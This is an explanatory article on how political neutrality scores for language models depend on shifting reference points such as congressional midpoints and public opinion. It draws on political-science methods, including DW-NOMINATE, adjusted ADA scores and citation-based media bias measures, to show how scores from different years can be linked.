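# Measuring political neutrality in language models when the reference point keeps shifting

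## What a political neutrality score measures

A political neutrality score measures how far a language model's writing departs from a point the tester treats as neutral. Language models are the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from a huge body of text to predict which words come next, and they use that ability to write replies. There is no settled way to do the scoring. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes, when discussing its own test, that political bias has no agreed definition. Half a year later, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) still called it unclear how to define neutrality for AI models.

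A language model usually receives a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the model, and it may, for instance, tell the model not to volunteer political opinions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that these instructions can change the replies substantially, so a score describes a model together with its system prompt. Because people are slow at reading thousands of replies, testers often use an AI grader, a second language model that scores the replies against written criteria. The grader in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, checked for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. Graders have their own quirks, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes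 rated two replies as equally good when one was pleasant and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

### Slant, neutrality and even-handedness

Slant is which political side a text favours and by how much, measured against a stated reference point that the tester has chosen to count as neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. On a score, neutrality appears as zero slant, or at least none that the test can detect. Even-handedness means giving opposing sides help that is equally useful, detailed and well supported. Anthropic's example of a failure is a model that writes three paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for its opposite.

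A model can easily be neutral by one measure and not by another. A model that recommends the centrist option whenever someone asks its opinion on taxes has no slant if the reference point is the centre, but it may still write a much better speech for one party than for the other. Another model might write equally good speeches for both parties but name one of them when a user asks how it would vote. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, graders first decide whether a reply is neutral. If it isn't, they then decide which way it leans, using signs such as the premises it accepts, what it leaves out and whether it demands more proof from one side.

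Political philosophers have long debated what a neutral state would look like, and some of their distinctions also apply to language models. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates the intention behind a policy, the policy itself and its expected effects. For a language model, the equivalents are what the developer was trying to do, how the replies treat each side, and what happens to users' opinions afterwards. OpenAI's instruction that its models avoid "steering users with an agenda" is a norm about intent.

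Patten illustrates a conflict with a playing field that a local authority opens to any team sport on identical terms. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so softball flourishes and the cricketers never find enough players for a match. The authority treats both groups alike and may have no opinion on the merits of either game, but the effects are very unequal. To even them out, it would have to do something extra for cricket, which means treating the two groups differently.

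According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally set aside neutrality of effect. Patten argues that almost no policy would meet that standard, since even basic liberties make things harder for unpopular ways of life. Neutrality of intent is too permissive. A government could give one church special privileges purely to strengthen its own authority, with no view on whether the church's doctrine is true, and still count as neutral. Patten chooses neutrality of treatment, and Anthropic and OpenAI do the same in practice, since their graders see only the replies.

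### Position minus reference point

Behind most scores lies a subtraction:

measured bias = the model's position − the reference point

A model's neutrality score can change even when the model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the learned numbers that determine its replies) and settings stay the same between tests. For example, a frozen model might sit at 45 on a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), with the average legislator as the reference point. If that average is 50 in the first year, the model scores 45 − 50 = −5, or five points to the conservative side. If an election then moves the average to 40, the same model scores 45 − 40 = +5, or five points to the liberal side.

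The change in the score equals the change in the model's position minus the change in the reference point. If a frozen model stays at 50 while the legislature's midpoint moves from 50 to 40 after an election, its score changes by ten points, all because of the legislature. Readers can't tell this from two scores from different years unless the tester also reports the reference point for each year. (Real midpoints do move, though measuring how far is a separate problem.) To score zero in both years of this example, a developer would have to shift its model from 50 to 40, ten points towards the winners of the election. A rival's model left at 50 would appear to have drifted ten points to the left.

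Scores for even-handedness use the same formula, but the position is the gap in quality between the replies to each side, and the reference point is a gap of zero, which stays the same whoever wins an election. Anthropic's test works this way, using paired prompts that match requests from opposing political sides. Elections can still affect the score through the choice and weighting of topics. OpenAI drew some of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties, which the parties rewrite. Anthropic weighted all its topic pairs equally, but suggested that an ideal test might weight them by current public opinion. If a model handles immigration less evenly than health care, that weighting would lower its score in any year when immigration dominates the news.

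### Contested and settled questions

Equal treatment is a sensible standard only for contested questions, where reasonable people disagree over values or the evidence is unsettled, such as how much of a budget should go to schools. If a question is settled, such as where to register to vote, a model should simply answer it. OpenAI and Anthropic make roughly the same distinction. OpenAI expects balanced coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, calls for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and for factual accuracy everywhere.

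A model that gives both sides of a settled question equal space produces false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Presenting a weak claim as equal to a strong one misleads readers about how credible the weak claim is. A grader that only compared the length of each side's case would give such a reply full marks. Fisher and colleagues also raise the possibility that the quality of the available information may differ between political sides, in which case balancing the coverage means including worse material.

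Sorting the questions takes judgment. Fisher and colleagues think a fixed decision tree would handle some of them badly, such as whether human activity causes climate change. The science is settled but the policy is not, and a user may be asking about either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart that senior experts arrived at in interviews. It first classifies the prompt by type, then applies the standard for that type to the reply. On this view, neutrality depends on both the prompt and the reply. A one-sided essay is a poor answer to an open question about gun control but a good one for a student who wants debate practice.

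The score also depends on whose authority the tester uses to decide that a question is settled. If the tester relies on a government agency's published answer, a new administration can revise that answer, and a model that hasn't changed will then fail a question it used to get right.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is out of reach, for AI or anyone else. Their premises are of uneven strength.

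Fisher and colleagues first argue that the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and so favours people who hold them. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, goes further, arguing that neutral politics is one conception of politics among many, including theocracy and Stalinism, and that no neutral argument can recommend it over the others. That seems correct, but it leaves room for some kinds of neutrality. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, which people adopt for reasons that are not neutral. For example, a country that stays out of its neighbours' quarrel to keep a third country's friendship is still neutral in that quarrel. Neutrality's dependence on values does rule out being neutral towards everyone, including those who reject tolerance, but Fisher and colleagues grant that narrower forms may be possible for people who accept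 those values.

The next premise is that the middle is itself a position. Moderates have views of their own, and a model that takes the midpoint sides with them. Iwasa gives a numerical example. Two citizens want −4 and 6 units of something from the state. If the state supplies 1, each is 5 units away from what they wanted. Now a third citizen arrives who wants exactly 1. The mean is still 1, but supplying it gives the newcomer exactly what they want while the other two remain 5 units away, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds drily that the state could approach neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion, but the largest difference between any two of them grows from 5 units to 10.

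This premise is sound as an objection to any test that places a model at one point on a line, but weaker as an objection to even-handedness. A state has to supply one amount, whereas a reply can describe three views without adopting any. Someone still has to choose which views to include, because no reply has room for them all.

Saying nothing isn't neutral either, according to Fisher and colleagues, because inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa illustrates this with a father whose two children each want his support in a dispute. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. Iwasa got the example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to distinguish neutrality from fairness. For Raz, the father who stays out may well be neutral, but his neutrality is unfair to the weaker child. On that reading, the premise that inaction favours the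 stronger side shows that inaction has unequal effects, as the playing field example did, but doesn't rule out equal treatment.

A language model that tries to stay neutral can favor the stronger side when that side is the status quo. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that avoids the question of how much to spend on schools by stating the current share of the budget. Some readers will take that as an endorsement of the current share, which is whatever the people in office last agreed on.

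Researchers can measure at least some of a model's short-run effects on voters. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, reports an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The remaining philosophical premise, that nobody could verify neutrality even if it occurred because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden, is therefore too strong about effects, though hard to dispute about intentions. It also leaves out how a model treats each side, which a tester can check by giving the model the same request hundreds of times with the sides swapped and comparing the answers. Whether developers should aim for zero effect is a separate question. Stray points out that a model trained to shift no votes would have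 to keep people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying. Stray's own standard, maximum equal approval, relies on asking people from each side whether an answer treats their view fairly.

Fisher and colleagues also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. Training data and human raters carry biases, and a model whose replies vary from run to run could be neutral on average but biased in a particular reply. This variation is a good reason to test many replies. The biased data is a reason to expect some slant in any current model, but it doesn't prove that no future method could remove it.

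### Neutrality by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* quotes Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, which is safe but unhelpful, presenting every reasonable view, and encouraging a market of openly biased models from which users can choose. Testers also accept imperfect neutrality. OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1, and even the replies it prepared to illustrate its own standard of objectivity do not score 0. The flowchart in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* ends with the verdict "approximate neutrality".

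Raz is an unexpected source of support for this position. Iwasa reports him as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality, and *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) likewise says that he thought it neither possible nor desirable. One of his arguments was that any judgment of neutrality depends on a baseline, that different baselines give conflicting judgments, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one. This is compatible with the remark about degrees only if "more neutral" is understood relative to a fixed reference point. If a second model scores 52 and the frozen one scores 45, the second is more neutral when the reference point is 50, because it is 2 points away and the frozen model is 5 away. If the reference point moves to 40, the frozen model is more neutral, because it is still 5 points away and the second is now 12 away.

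Raz may be right that reason cannot single out one correct reference point, but we can still check how much each one depends on who holds power. Someone who wants to know how far a model stands from today's Congress should get a new answer after an election, as long as nobody reports the difference as a change in the model. But if a score claims to measure the model's own neutrality, it should not change for an unchanged model only because different people took office. A score that uses the average legislator as its reference point would fail this test, while one based on equal treatment can pass if the government of the day decides neither the list of topics nor which questions count as contested or settled.

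## How the political midpoint moves, and how scores from different years are linked

A legislature's midpoint moves when voters elect different people or when a party changes its position on an issue. A midpoint based on public opinion also moves, often in the opposite direction. The list of questions on which people expect balance changes too. These changes can all happen within a year or two of one election and partly cancel out in a single score, so a tester has to measure each one separately.

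### New people in office

The usual measure of ideology in Congress is DW-NOMINATE, whose first version Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the early 1980s. It treats every recorded vote as a choice between two positions and assumes that legislators usually vote for the one nearer their own. It then searches for the set of member positions that best accounts for the votes. Scores on the main dimension, roughly economic left to right, run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

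Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* compares the Congress of 1971–72 with that of 2021–22. The average score of House Democrats moved from about −0.31 to −0.38, and that of House Republicans from 0.25 to nearly 0.51. The midpoint of the two averages therefore moved from −0.03 to about 0.065, a shift of just under 0.1 in the conservative direction.

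One election can move the average House member almost as far. The parties are 0.89 apart, so each of the 435 seats that changes hands moves the average by about 0.002. A swing of forty seats, roughly the Democrats' gain in 2018, moves it by 0.08, or four points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The position of the median member can jump further than the average. In 1971–72, according to Pew Research Center, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, so many members were in the middle. That overlap ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004. The median member now belongs to whichever party has the majority, and a change of majority moves the median across the gap between the parties. A change of five seats might be enough to do this, although it would move the average by only 0.01. If a tester uses the median legislator as the reference point, it will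 probably change little for long periods and then jump suddenly.

Much of the long-run change came from new members replacing old ones. Democrats from outside the former Confederate states averaged −0.388 in 1971–72 and −0.381 fifty years later, so they did not move left. The party's average moved because its Southern members, who once averaged −0.144, became fewer and more liberal. Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric* describes very conservative Republicans replacing moderate Republicans and Southern Democrats. The five senators who won in 2010 with the backing of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, averaged 0.795. Members who stay in office sometimes change how they vote too, so replacement explains only part of the change.

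The distance between the parties is still growing. CNS Maryland's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) reports that they are further apart than at any time in the last 80 years, and Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that 2025 was the most partisan year for floor votes since its count began. As the gap widens, each seat that one party wins from the other moves the midpoint further.

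People draw conclusions from these scores that the scores can't support. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* criticizes people who cite a graph of the party averages as proof that only Republicans have moved. DW-NOMINATE compares members with one another on whatever bills reach the floor. If both parties came to accept a policy they used to fight over, the votes on it would stop and the scores would not show the change. A score of 0 means that a member is moderate only in terms of the votes of that era.

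### When a party changes its mind

Trade is a recent example. In November 1993 the House approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 234 votes to 200. Republicans favoured it by 132 to 43, and most Democrats voted no. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the national emergency that President Trump had used as the legal basis for tariffs on Canada, with the entire Democratic caucus and only four Republicans in favour.

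The Washington Times (2026) reported on a scorecard from the Institute for Legislative Analysis (ILA) that rates members of Congress against a standard of limited government. The number of Republicans scoring above 90% fell from 63 in 2023 to 27 in 2025. The ILA noted that the party, which had once stressed free trade, was making wider use of tariffs. Tariffs can't explain the whole fall, because the scorecard covers many issues and narrow majorities also forced Republicans to compromise.

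A model that is never updated and always argues for free trade would have agreed with most House Republicans in 1993 and with nearly every Senate Democrat in 2025. If a tester labels each answer by the party that supports it at the time, the model's score on this question moves left even though its answers haven't changed. If the tester labels free trade "conservative" once and never revises the label, the model's score stays the same and Republicans appear to have moved left. Either method is defensible, but the tester has to state which one they used.

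DW-NOMINATE can miss it when two parties trade places on one issue, such as tariffs. Members still vote with their own party and against the other, so the parties' average scores may hardly change. The midpoint on tariffs has then moved a long way while the general midpoint has not, which is a reason to report scores issue by issue.

### Public opinion and the thermostat

The public tends to want less of whatever the government has just increased. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared this with a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops calling once the room is warm enough. The model is again a subtraction:

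relative preference = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy

Most surveys record the relative preference, because interviewers ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Someone who thinks 100 is the right level of defence spending will answer "too little" when the budget is 90 and "too much" after it rises to 110, without having changed their mind.

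Wlezien tested the idea on American surveys and federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. The measure of opinion was net support, the percentage of people answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". For every 1% that Congress added to defence appropriations after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. Net support rose with dislike of the Soviet Union. It also drifted upward by about 11.5 points a year, so with attitudes to the Soviet Union unchanged, appropriations had to grow by roughly 4.3% a year to keep net support level.

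The defence estimate rests on only fifteen yearly observations, though it held up fairly well, at 2.46 points, when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases. The response to social spending was much weaker. People hardly reacted to the budgets of particular programmes, apart from welfare, but a 1% rise in total social appropriations lowered net support by 0.18 points. Wlezien suggested that people hear less about those budgets. His later work with Stuart Soroka, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), found that newspapers and television signal the direction of policy well, and that the public as a whole, including the less informed, responds to it.

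The trend a test finds in a model's politics can depend on whether it compares the model with the public or with legislators. Suppose a conservative party wins an election and cuts social spending. The average legislator is now further right, while more of the public says the government spends too little. A model that hasn't changed will look more liberal than before when compared with Congress and less liberal when compared with the public, so two honest testers could publish opposite trends for it in the same year.

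*The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, applies the thermostat model to partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. It puts issues of cultural shift in a separate class, where changing values produce long trends in opinion. In Gallup's polls, for example, support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, under both Democratic and Republican presidents. On an issue like this, a frozen model slowly becomes more conservative relative to the public, and a change of government does little to reverse that.

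### Which questions are open

The set of contested questions also changes over time. The second dimension of DW-NOMINATE used to pick up issues that cut across the parties, such as civil rights and abortion. According to Pew Research Center, that dimension has faded since about 2000, and members of Congress now vote on almost every issue along liberal–conservative lines. A tester can now write a "Democratic" prompt and a "Republican" prompt on a topic that once divided each party internally, so a list of topics drawn up in 1975 would look quite different from one drawn up today.

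The media scholar Daniel Hallin gave the best-known account of how journalists sort questions into open and closed. Hallin (1986), in *The "Uncensored War"*, studied coverage of the Vietnam War, using everything the New York Times printed about it from 1961 to 1965 and hundreds of television reports from 1965 to 1973. The account divides political opinion into three spheres:

- The sphere of consensus holds what everyone supposedly agrees on. Journalists feel no need to present an opposing view here.
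- The sphere of legitimate controversy is the region of elections and legislative debates. Journalists try to be balanced and objective inside it.
- The sphere of deviance holds views that journalists and the political mainstream consider unworthy of a hearing. Journalists leave these views out, or report them as unacceptable.

Balance is a duty only in the middle sphere, so whoever sets its boundaries influences which issues get balanced treatment. Hallin defined the sphere by the issues that the "major established actors" of American politics recognise. The press critic Jay Rosen adds in *Audience Atomization Overcome* (PressThink, 2009) that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it, and that a powerful person can break up a consensus by questioning it. Public opinion and social behaviour also move the boundaries, but politicians can move them fastest.

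Rosen's main example is the run-up to the Iraq war. He argues that political journalists treated President Bush's case for war as a matter of consensus and its opponents as deviant. Some journalists rejected this reading, and one newspaper columnist called it flawed conventional wisdom. But if Rosen is right, a reporter could follow the rules of balance and still leave out one side of a decision to go to war.

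Developers of language models face the same problem when they ask for balance only on questions with several "legitimate" viewpoints, as OpenAI does. A frozen model also keeps the boundary between settled and open questions that it learned in training, so it may still give an unqualified answer to a question that a president has since reopened.

### Indexing

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett made the more testable claim that journalists "index" the range of views they report to the range that prominent officials express. On his account, critics get a hearing while officials disagree but disappear from the news once that disagreement ends, whatever the public thinks. The claim is about the range of views reported, not how much airtime incumbents get.

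Bennett had seen hints of it in conversation. An ABC News executive defended a report that showed red arrows spreading from Cuba to Nicaragua and on to El Salvador, saying it accurately described the government's analysis. When the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw was asked why El Salvador had dropped out of the news, he asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped discussing it.

The test case was Nicaragua. The Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund the contras, a rebel army fighting the country's left-wing government. The House resisted for three years and then gave way in 1986, after a campaign that accused wavering members of being soft on communism. Bennett and two coders read the index entries for 2,148 New York Times articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 came from officials and 139 came from domestic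 sources outside government.

Across 17 periods, opposition on the newspaper's opinion pages rose and fell with the congressional opposition reported in its news pages. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how Bennett counted editorial opposition (1 would be a perfect match). In the period when the House reversed its position, opposition from officials fell from 19% of all the opinions in the newspaper to 5%, and editorial opposition dropped too. Public opposition had not fallen with them. It averaged nearly 60% in Harris polls over the controversy, but only five of the 1,860 news stories mentioned a poll in the headline.

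The fall in 1986 is the most persuasive part of this, because Bennett had predicted it and because the Times, with its liberal editorial page, had good reason to keep objecting. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Bennett measured congressional opposition by what the Times reported of it, so the correlations compare one part of the newspaper with another. Both quantities in the higher correlation are also shares of the same total, so a week with more coverage of other voices would lower both. The study also covers only one newspaper and one foreign-policy issue, the kind of subject on which Bennett expected indexing to work best.

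Hallin's research on Vietnam suggests the same. In Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018), Hallin says that the media were more followers than leaders as opinion turned against the war, and that they followed not only policy-makers but also the wider public and the troops. American coverage of Iraq similarly shifted from uncritical to critical, especially around the 2006 congressional elections.

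But Hallin also describes coverage that indexing explains poorly. Journalists covering Iraq reported far more on civilian casualties, partly because of Al Jazeera and partly because civilians could record events on their phones. The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became news because soldiers had photographed themselves committing it, so no official had to raise it first. Bennett also allowed for exceptions, including elections, protests and times when official opinion is in disarray. Indexing is probably best understood as a strong tendency in coverage of foreign and military policy that events and new sources of information can override.

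Where it does hold, what counts as balanced coverage depends on who has power. A report that quoted two opponents of contra aid for every supporter would have matched the House in 1984 but looked one-sided by the summer of 1986, though public opinion had hardly changed. A test that uses the range of views in mainstream news as the reference point for a language model therefore also depends, indirectly, on who has power. Bennett's own standard was a compromise that gives officials a privileged voice unless they shut out a stable majority of the public or their conduct raises doubts about propriety.

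### Correcting a scale that drifts

The measuring instrument can change as well as the reference point. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, picks a set of votes in Congress each year and rates members from 0 to 100 by how often they voted its way. If one year it picks votes on which fewer members agree with it, scores fall even if nobody has become more conservative.

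Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, describe two ways that such a scale can change. It can shift, so that everyone gains or loses the same number of points, and it can stretch, so that the same difference in views produces a larger gap in scores. Their correction treats each year's scores as a straight-line function of members' real positions:

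raw score = a + b × underlying position

Here a is the year's shift and b its stretch. One year serves as the base, with a = 0 and b = 1, and members who served in several years link the other years to it. If those members all score ten points higher in a new year, the method attributes the ten points to the scale and sets a at 10. Subtracting a from a raw score and dividing by b then converts the score back into a position. Groseclose and colleagues compare the result to an index of consumer prices, which lets people compare a wage from 1960 with one from 1990.

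The method depends on the assumption that the average position of members who stay in Congress does not change. Individuals may drift left or right as long as the drifts cancel out. If every returning member became five points more liberal in one year, the method would add five to a and show no change. Research mostly finds that legislators' positions are stable over short periods, but party pressure can push many of them the same way at once, and a reversal like the Republican one on tariffs involves half the chamber.

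The adjusted scores show that the average member of Congress became much more liberal between 1947 and 1994, then more conservative. The method assumes that returning members' positions do not change on average, so newcomers must account for this trend. Groseclose and colleagues checked the scores against ratings by the American Conservative Union and found that the adjusted scores, but not the raw scores, were valid for comparing years. They also reran two earlier studies to show how much the choice of raw or adjusted scores can change a researcher's conclusions.

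*Revisiting Adjusted ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007* (2017) replicated the earlier figures and added the years 2000 to 2007. Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo also used adjusted scores to place news outlets on the same scale as politicians.

Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, placed presidents, senators, representatives and Supreme Court justices on one scale, although these groups never vote together. The method relies on bridging information, such as a senator's public statement about how the Court should have decided a case. Positions on the same question can then link two institutions even if nobody has served in both.

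### Linking tests of language models

Tests of language models drift for the same reasons as ADA scores. Testers replace old questions with new ones, and they upgrade the AI grader. Frozen models can do the job that long-serving members of Congress do. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and higher scores are again more liberal:

| Model | Score on the old questions | Score on the new questions |
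|---|---|---|
| Frozen model A | 20 | 28 |
| Frozen model B | 40 | 46 |
| Frozen model C | 60 | 64 |
| New model | not tested | 55 |

Each 20-point step on the old questions corresponds to an 18-point step on the new ones, so b = 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. Using model A's scores, a = 28 − 0.9 × 20 = 10, and the other two models fit the same line. The new model's 55 converts to (55 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 50 on the old scale. Without the conversion, if the developer's previous model scored 50, the new one would seem to be five points further left.

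Real scores would not fall exactly on a line. If model C had scored 66 on the new questions, the best-fitting line would put the new model at about 48.8, so a two-point error in one frozen model's score shifts the answer by more than one point. More frozen models would help, particularly if they cover the whole range. With these three, a tester has no data on how a score of 90 on the old questions translates to the new ones.

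Frozen models have an advantage over legislators because they don't change. The conversion also corrects for a change of grader, provided the new grader treats old and new models alike. But it can't distinguish a harder set of questions from a set on a different subject. If all three frozen models lean further left on immigration than on taxes, a new test with more immigration questions will raise their scores, and the conversion will remove that rise as if it were a fault in the scale.

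Anchor models can be hard to keep available, because companies withdraw old models and nobody outside the company can then ask them new questions. Models whose weights are free to download are safer anchors, because a tester can store a copy. Otherwise, each new test has to be given to some of the same models as the last one before they are withdrawn, and small errors build up from one test to the next.

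Old models' training data also doesn't cover recent events. Suppose half of the new questions concern such events, and the old models give vague replies that the grader scores at 50. Models that scored 20, 40 and 60 on the old questions would then score 35, 45 and 55 on the new ones, which gives a = 25 and b = 0.5. If a new model has been trained on data about these events and scores 30 throughout, its score would convert to (30 − 25) ÷ 0.5 = 10, which makes it look 20 points more conservative than it is. A tester can avoid this by linking only through questions that the old models can answer, or by supplying a short news briefing, though the briefing's wording could introduce its own slant.

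Linking makes scores from different years comparable, but it does not show which score is neutral. In the example, 50 is the middle of the old scale, and if the old questions were lopsided, the converted scores will be skewed too. The tester still needs a reference point for each year. For Congress, Voteview's *Polarization in Congress* has downloadable averages for each party and chamber, but they are on the DW-NOMINATE scale. Before subtracting one of them from a model's score, the tester needs a bridge like Bailey's, such as asking the model how it would vote on bills that Congress has already decided.

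## Measuring slant by whom an outlet cites

To put a newspaper on the same scale as a member of Congress, a tester needs something that both of them do. Newspapers don't vote on bills, but reporters and politicians both quote think tanks (research organisations that try to influence policy) and campaign groups. In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo used these citations to compare the two. If a newspaper cites one group twice as often as another, they ask what ADA score a legislator with the same two-to-one ratio would have, and give the newspaper that score. They therefore don't have to decide for themselves whether a group like the Brookings Institution is liberal or moderate, which people have argued about for years.

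### Counting the citations

Groseclose and Milyo started with a published list of 200 prominent groups, which included think tanks and campaigning groups such as the National Rifle Association and the Sierra Club. They searched the Congressional Record for citations of these groups from 1993 to 2002, then searched the news stories of 20 outlets. They measured the politics of each member of Congress by adjusted ADA scores, averaged over 1993 to 1999.

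Groseclose and Milyo left out editorials, letters and book reviews. They also dropped citations that a speaker or reporter made only to criticise the group, which were about 5% of those in Congress and 1% of those in the media. They excluded citations with a label, as in "even the conservative Heritage Foundation", because they wanted cases in which the group appeared as a disinterested expert. Including labelled citations would have moved the New York Times, for example, 3.8 points to the conservative side, because it labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones. Because some of the coding was subjective, they hired assistants so that supporters of Al Gore and of George W. Bush each coded about half of the data.

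In the raw counts, the media cited Brookings 1,392 times and the conservative Heritage Foundation 288 times, while members of Congress cited Heritage more often than Brookings, 369 times to 320.

### The choice model

The model assumes that a member who is about to cite a group picks the one that brings the most benefit. For member i and group j,

benefit = aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- xᵢ is the member's average adjusted ADA score.
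- aⱼ is the group's general appeal to people of any politics, for instance because of a reputation for good research.
- bⱼ is the amount by which that appeal rises with each extra point on the member's ADA score.
- eᵢⱼ is a random element that stands for everything else.

With a standard assumption about how the random element varies, the probability that member i cites group j is

P(i cites j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖxᵢ)

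where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every group k in the sample. The same formula applies to outlet m, with cₘ, the outlet's unknown ADA score, in place of xᵢ. A computer then searches for the values of a, b and c that make the observed citations most likely. Estimating every group separately would have taken over two weeks, so Groseclose and Milyo did this for the 44 groups that the media cited most and merged the rest into six clusters.

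Only differences between groups matter here. Heritage is the baseline, with a and b set to zero. Brookings has a b of 0.038 and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) 0.026, a gap of 0.012. The average Democrat in the data scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1, a difference of 68.2. The Democrat's odds of citing Brookings rather than AEI are therefore exp(0.012 × 68.2), or about 2.3, times the Republican's. This means Brookings is more liberal than AEI, but both could still be left of centre, or both right of it.

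### The scores

Ten of the 20 outlets are listed here. The standard error indicates how far chance might have thrown the estimate off.

| Outlet (news only) | Period | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Jan–Apr 2002 | 85.1 | 3.9 |
| New York Times | Jul 2001–Apr 2002 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| CBS Evening News | 1990–2003 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| Washington Post | Jan–Apr 2002 | 66.6 | 2.5 |
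| NPR Morning Edition | 1992–2003 | 66.3 | 1.0 |
| USA Today | Jan–Aug 2002 | 63.4 | 2.7 |
| ABC World News Tonight | 1994–2003 | 61.0 | 1.7 |
| NewsHour with Jim Lehrer | 1999–2003 | 55.8 | 2.3 |
| Fox News Special Report | 1998–2003 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| Washington Times | Jan–Apr 2002 | 35.4 | 2.7 |

Groseclose and Milyo put the centre at 50.1, their estimate for the average American voter. They averaged House and Senate scores for 1995 to 1999, weighted senators by the population of their states, and added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. They preferred averages to medians because few members were in the middle. Over those five years the Senate median averaged 58.2 and the House median 40.6, a gap of nearly 18 points.

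Eighteen of the 20 outlets are to the left of the centre, 50.1. The same eighteen are to the left of 54.0, an alternative centre based on the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994. The ranking by distance from the centre is less stable. With the alternative centre, Special Report falls from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth.

The Wall Street Journal's score is surprising because its editorial page is known for being conservative. Groseclose and Milyo answer that the newsroom is separate from the editorial page, and that another study, of headlines about the economy, also placed the paper's news pages well to the left. The Drudge Report, a website with a conservative reputation, scored 60.4, but only five of its 311 citations came from items Matt Drudge wrote. The rest came from other outlets' stories that the site linked to.

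### How the scale can stretch

A version with only two groups, L and R, shows how these scores depend on Congress. Suppose that a member with a score of 50 cites the two equally often. Then

ln(citations of L ÷ citations of R) = k(x − 50)

The left side is the log odds of citing L over R, x is the ADA score, and k is group L's b minus group R's b. A high k means liberals and conservatives cite very different groups. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so if k = 0.0231, an outlet that cites L twice as often as R scores 50 + 0.693 ÷ 0.0231 = 80.

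Suppose that members of Congress become more partisan in their choice of sources and k doubles to 0.0462. The outlet still cites L twice as often as R, but its score drops from 80 to 50 + 0.693 ÷ 0.0462 = 65, because a two-to-one ratio is now typical of a member at 65. The outlet appears to have moved fifteen points towards the centre without any change in its reporting.

A change in a group's reputation has a similar effect. If k stays at 0.0231 but every member's ratio of L to R rises by a factor of about 1.41, the outlet again scores 65. Groseclose and Milyo want this result. They write that if events make liberal think tanks more credible and moderates in Congress cite them more, an unbiased outlet must also cite them more.

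An election can also move the political centre, which changes an outlet's measured bias even if nobody's citation habits change. A frozen model's measured bias changes in the same way. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, calls the centre "a moving target" for this reason. To remain unbiased by this measure, an outlet would have to change whom it cites after each major congressional election.

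Control of the debating schedule matters less, because the method uses only the proportions in which a legislator cites different groups. Groseclose and Milyo imagine a rule that halves Democrats' speaking time. A senator such as Joe Lieberman would then cite fewer groups in total, but in the same proportions.

### Reporters and politicians cite for different reasons

The method assumes that reporters and politicians choose sources in the same way. The law professor Orin Kerr doubts this in *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?*. He says reporters cite think tanks to inform readers about the reasonable range of views, whereas politicians cite them to persuade, and so look for the most respectable source that already agrees with them. He still expects the two habits to correlate.

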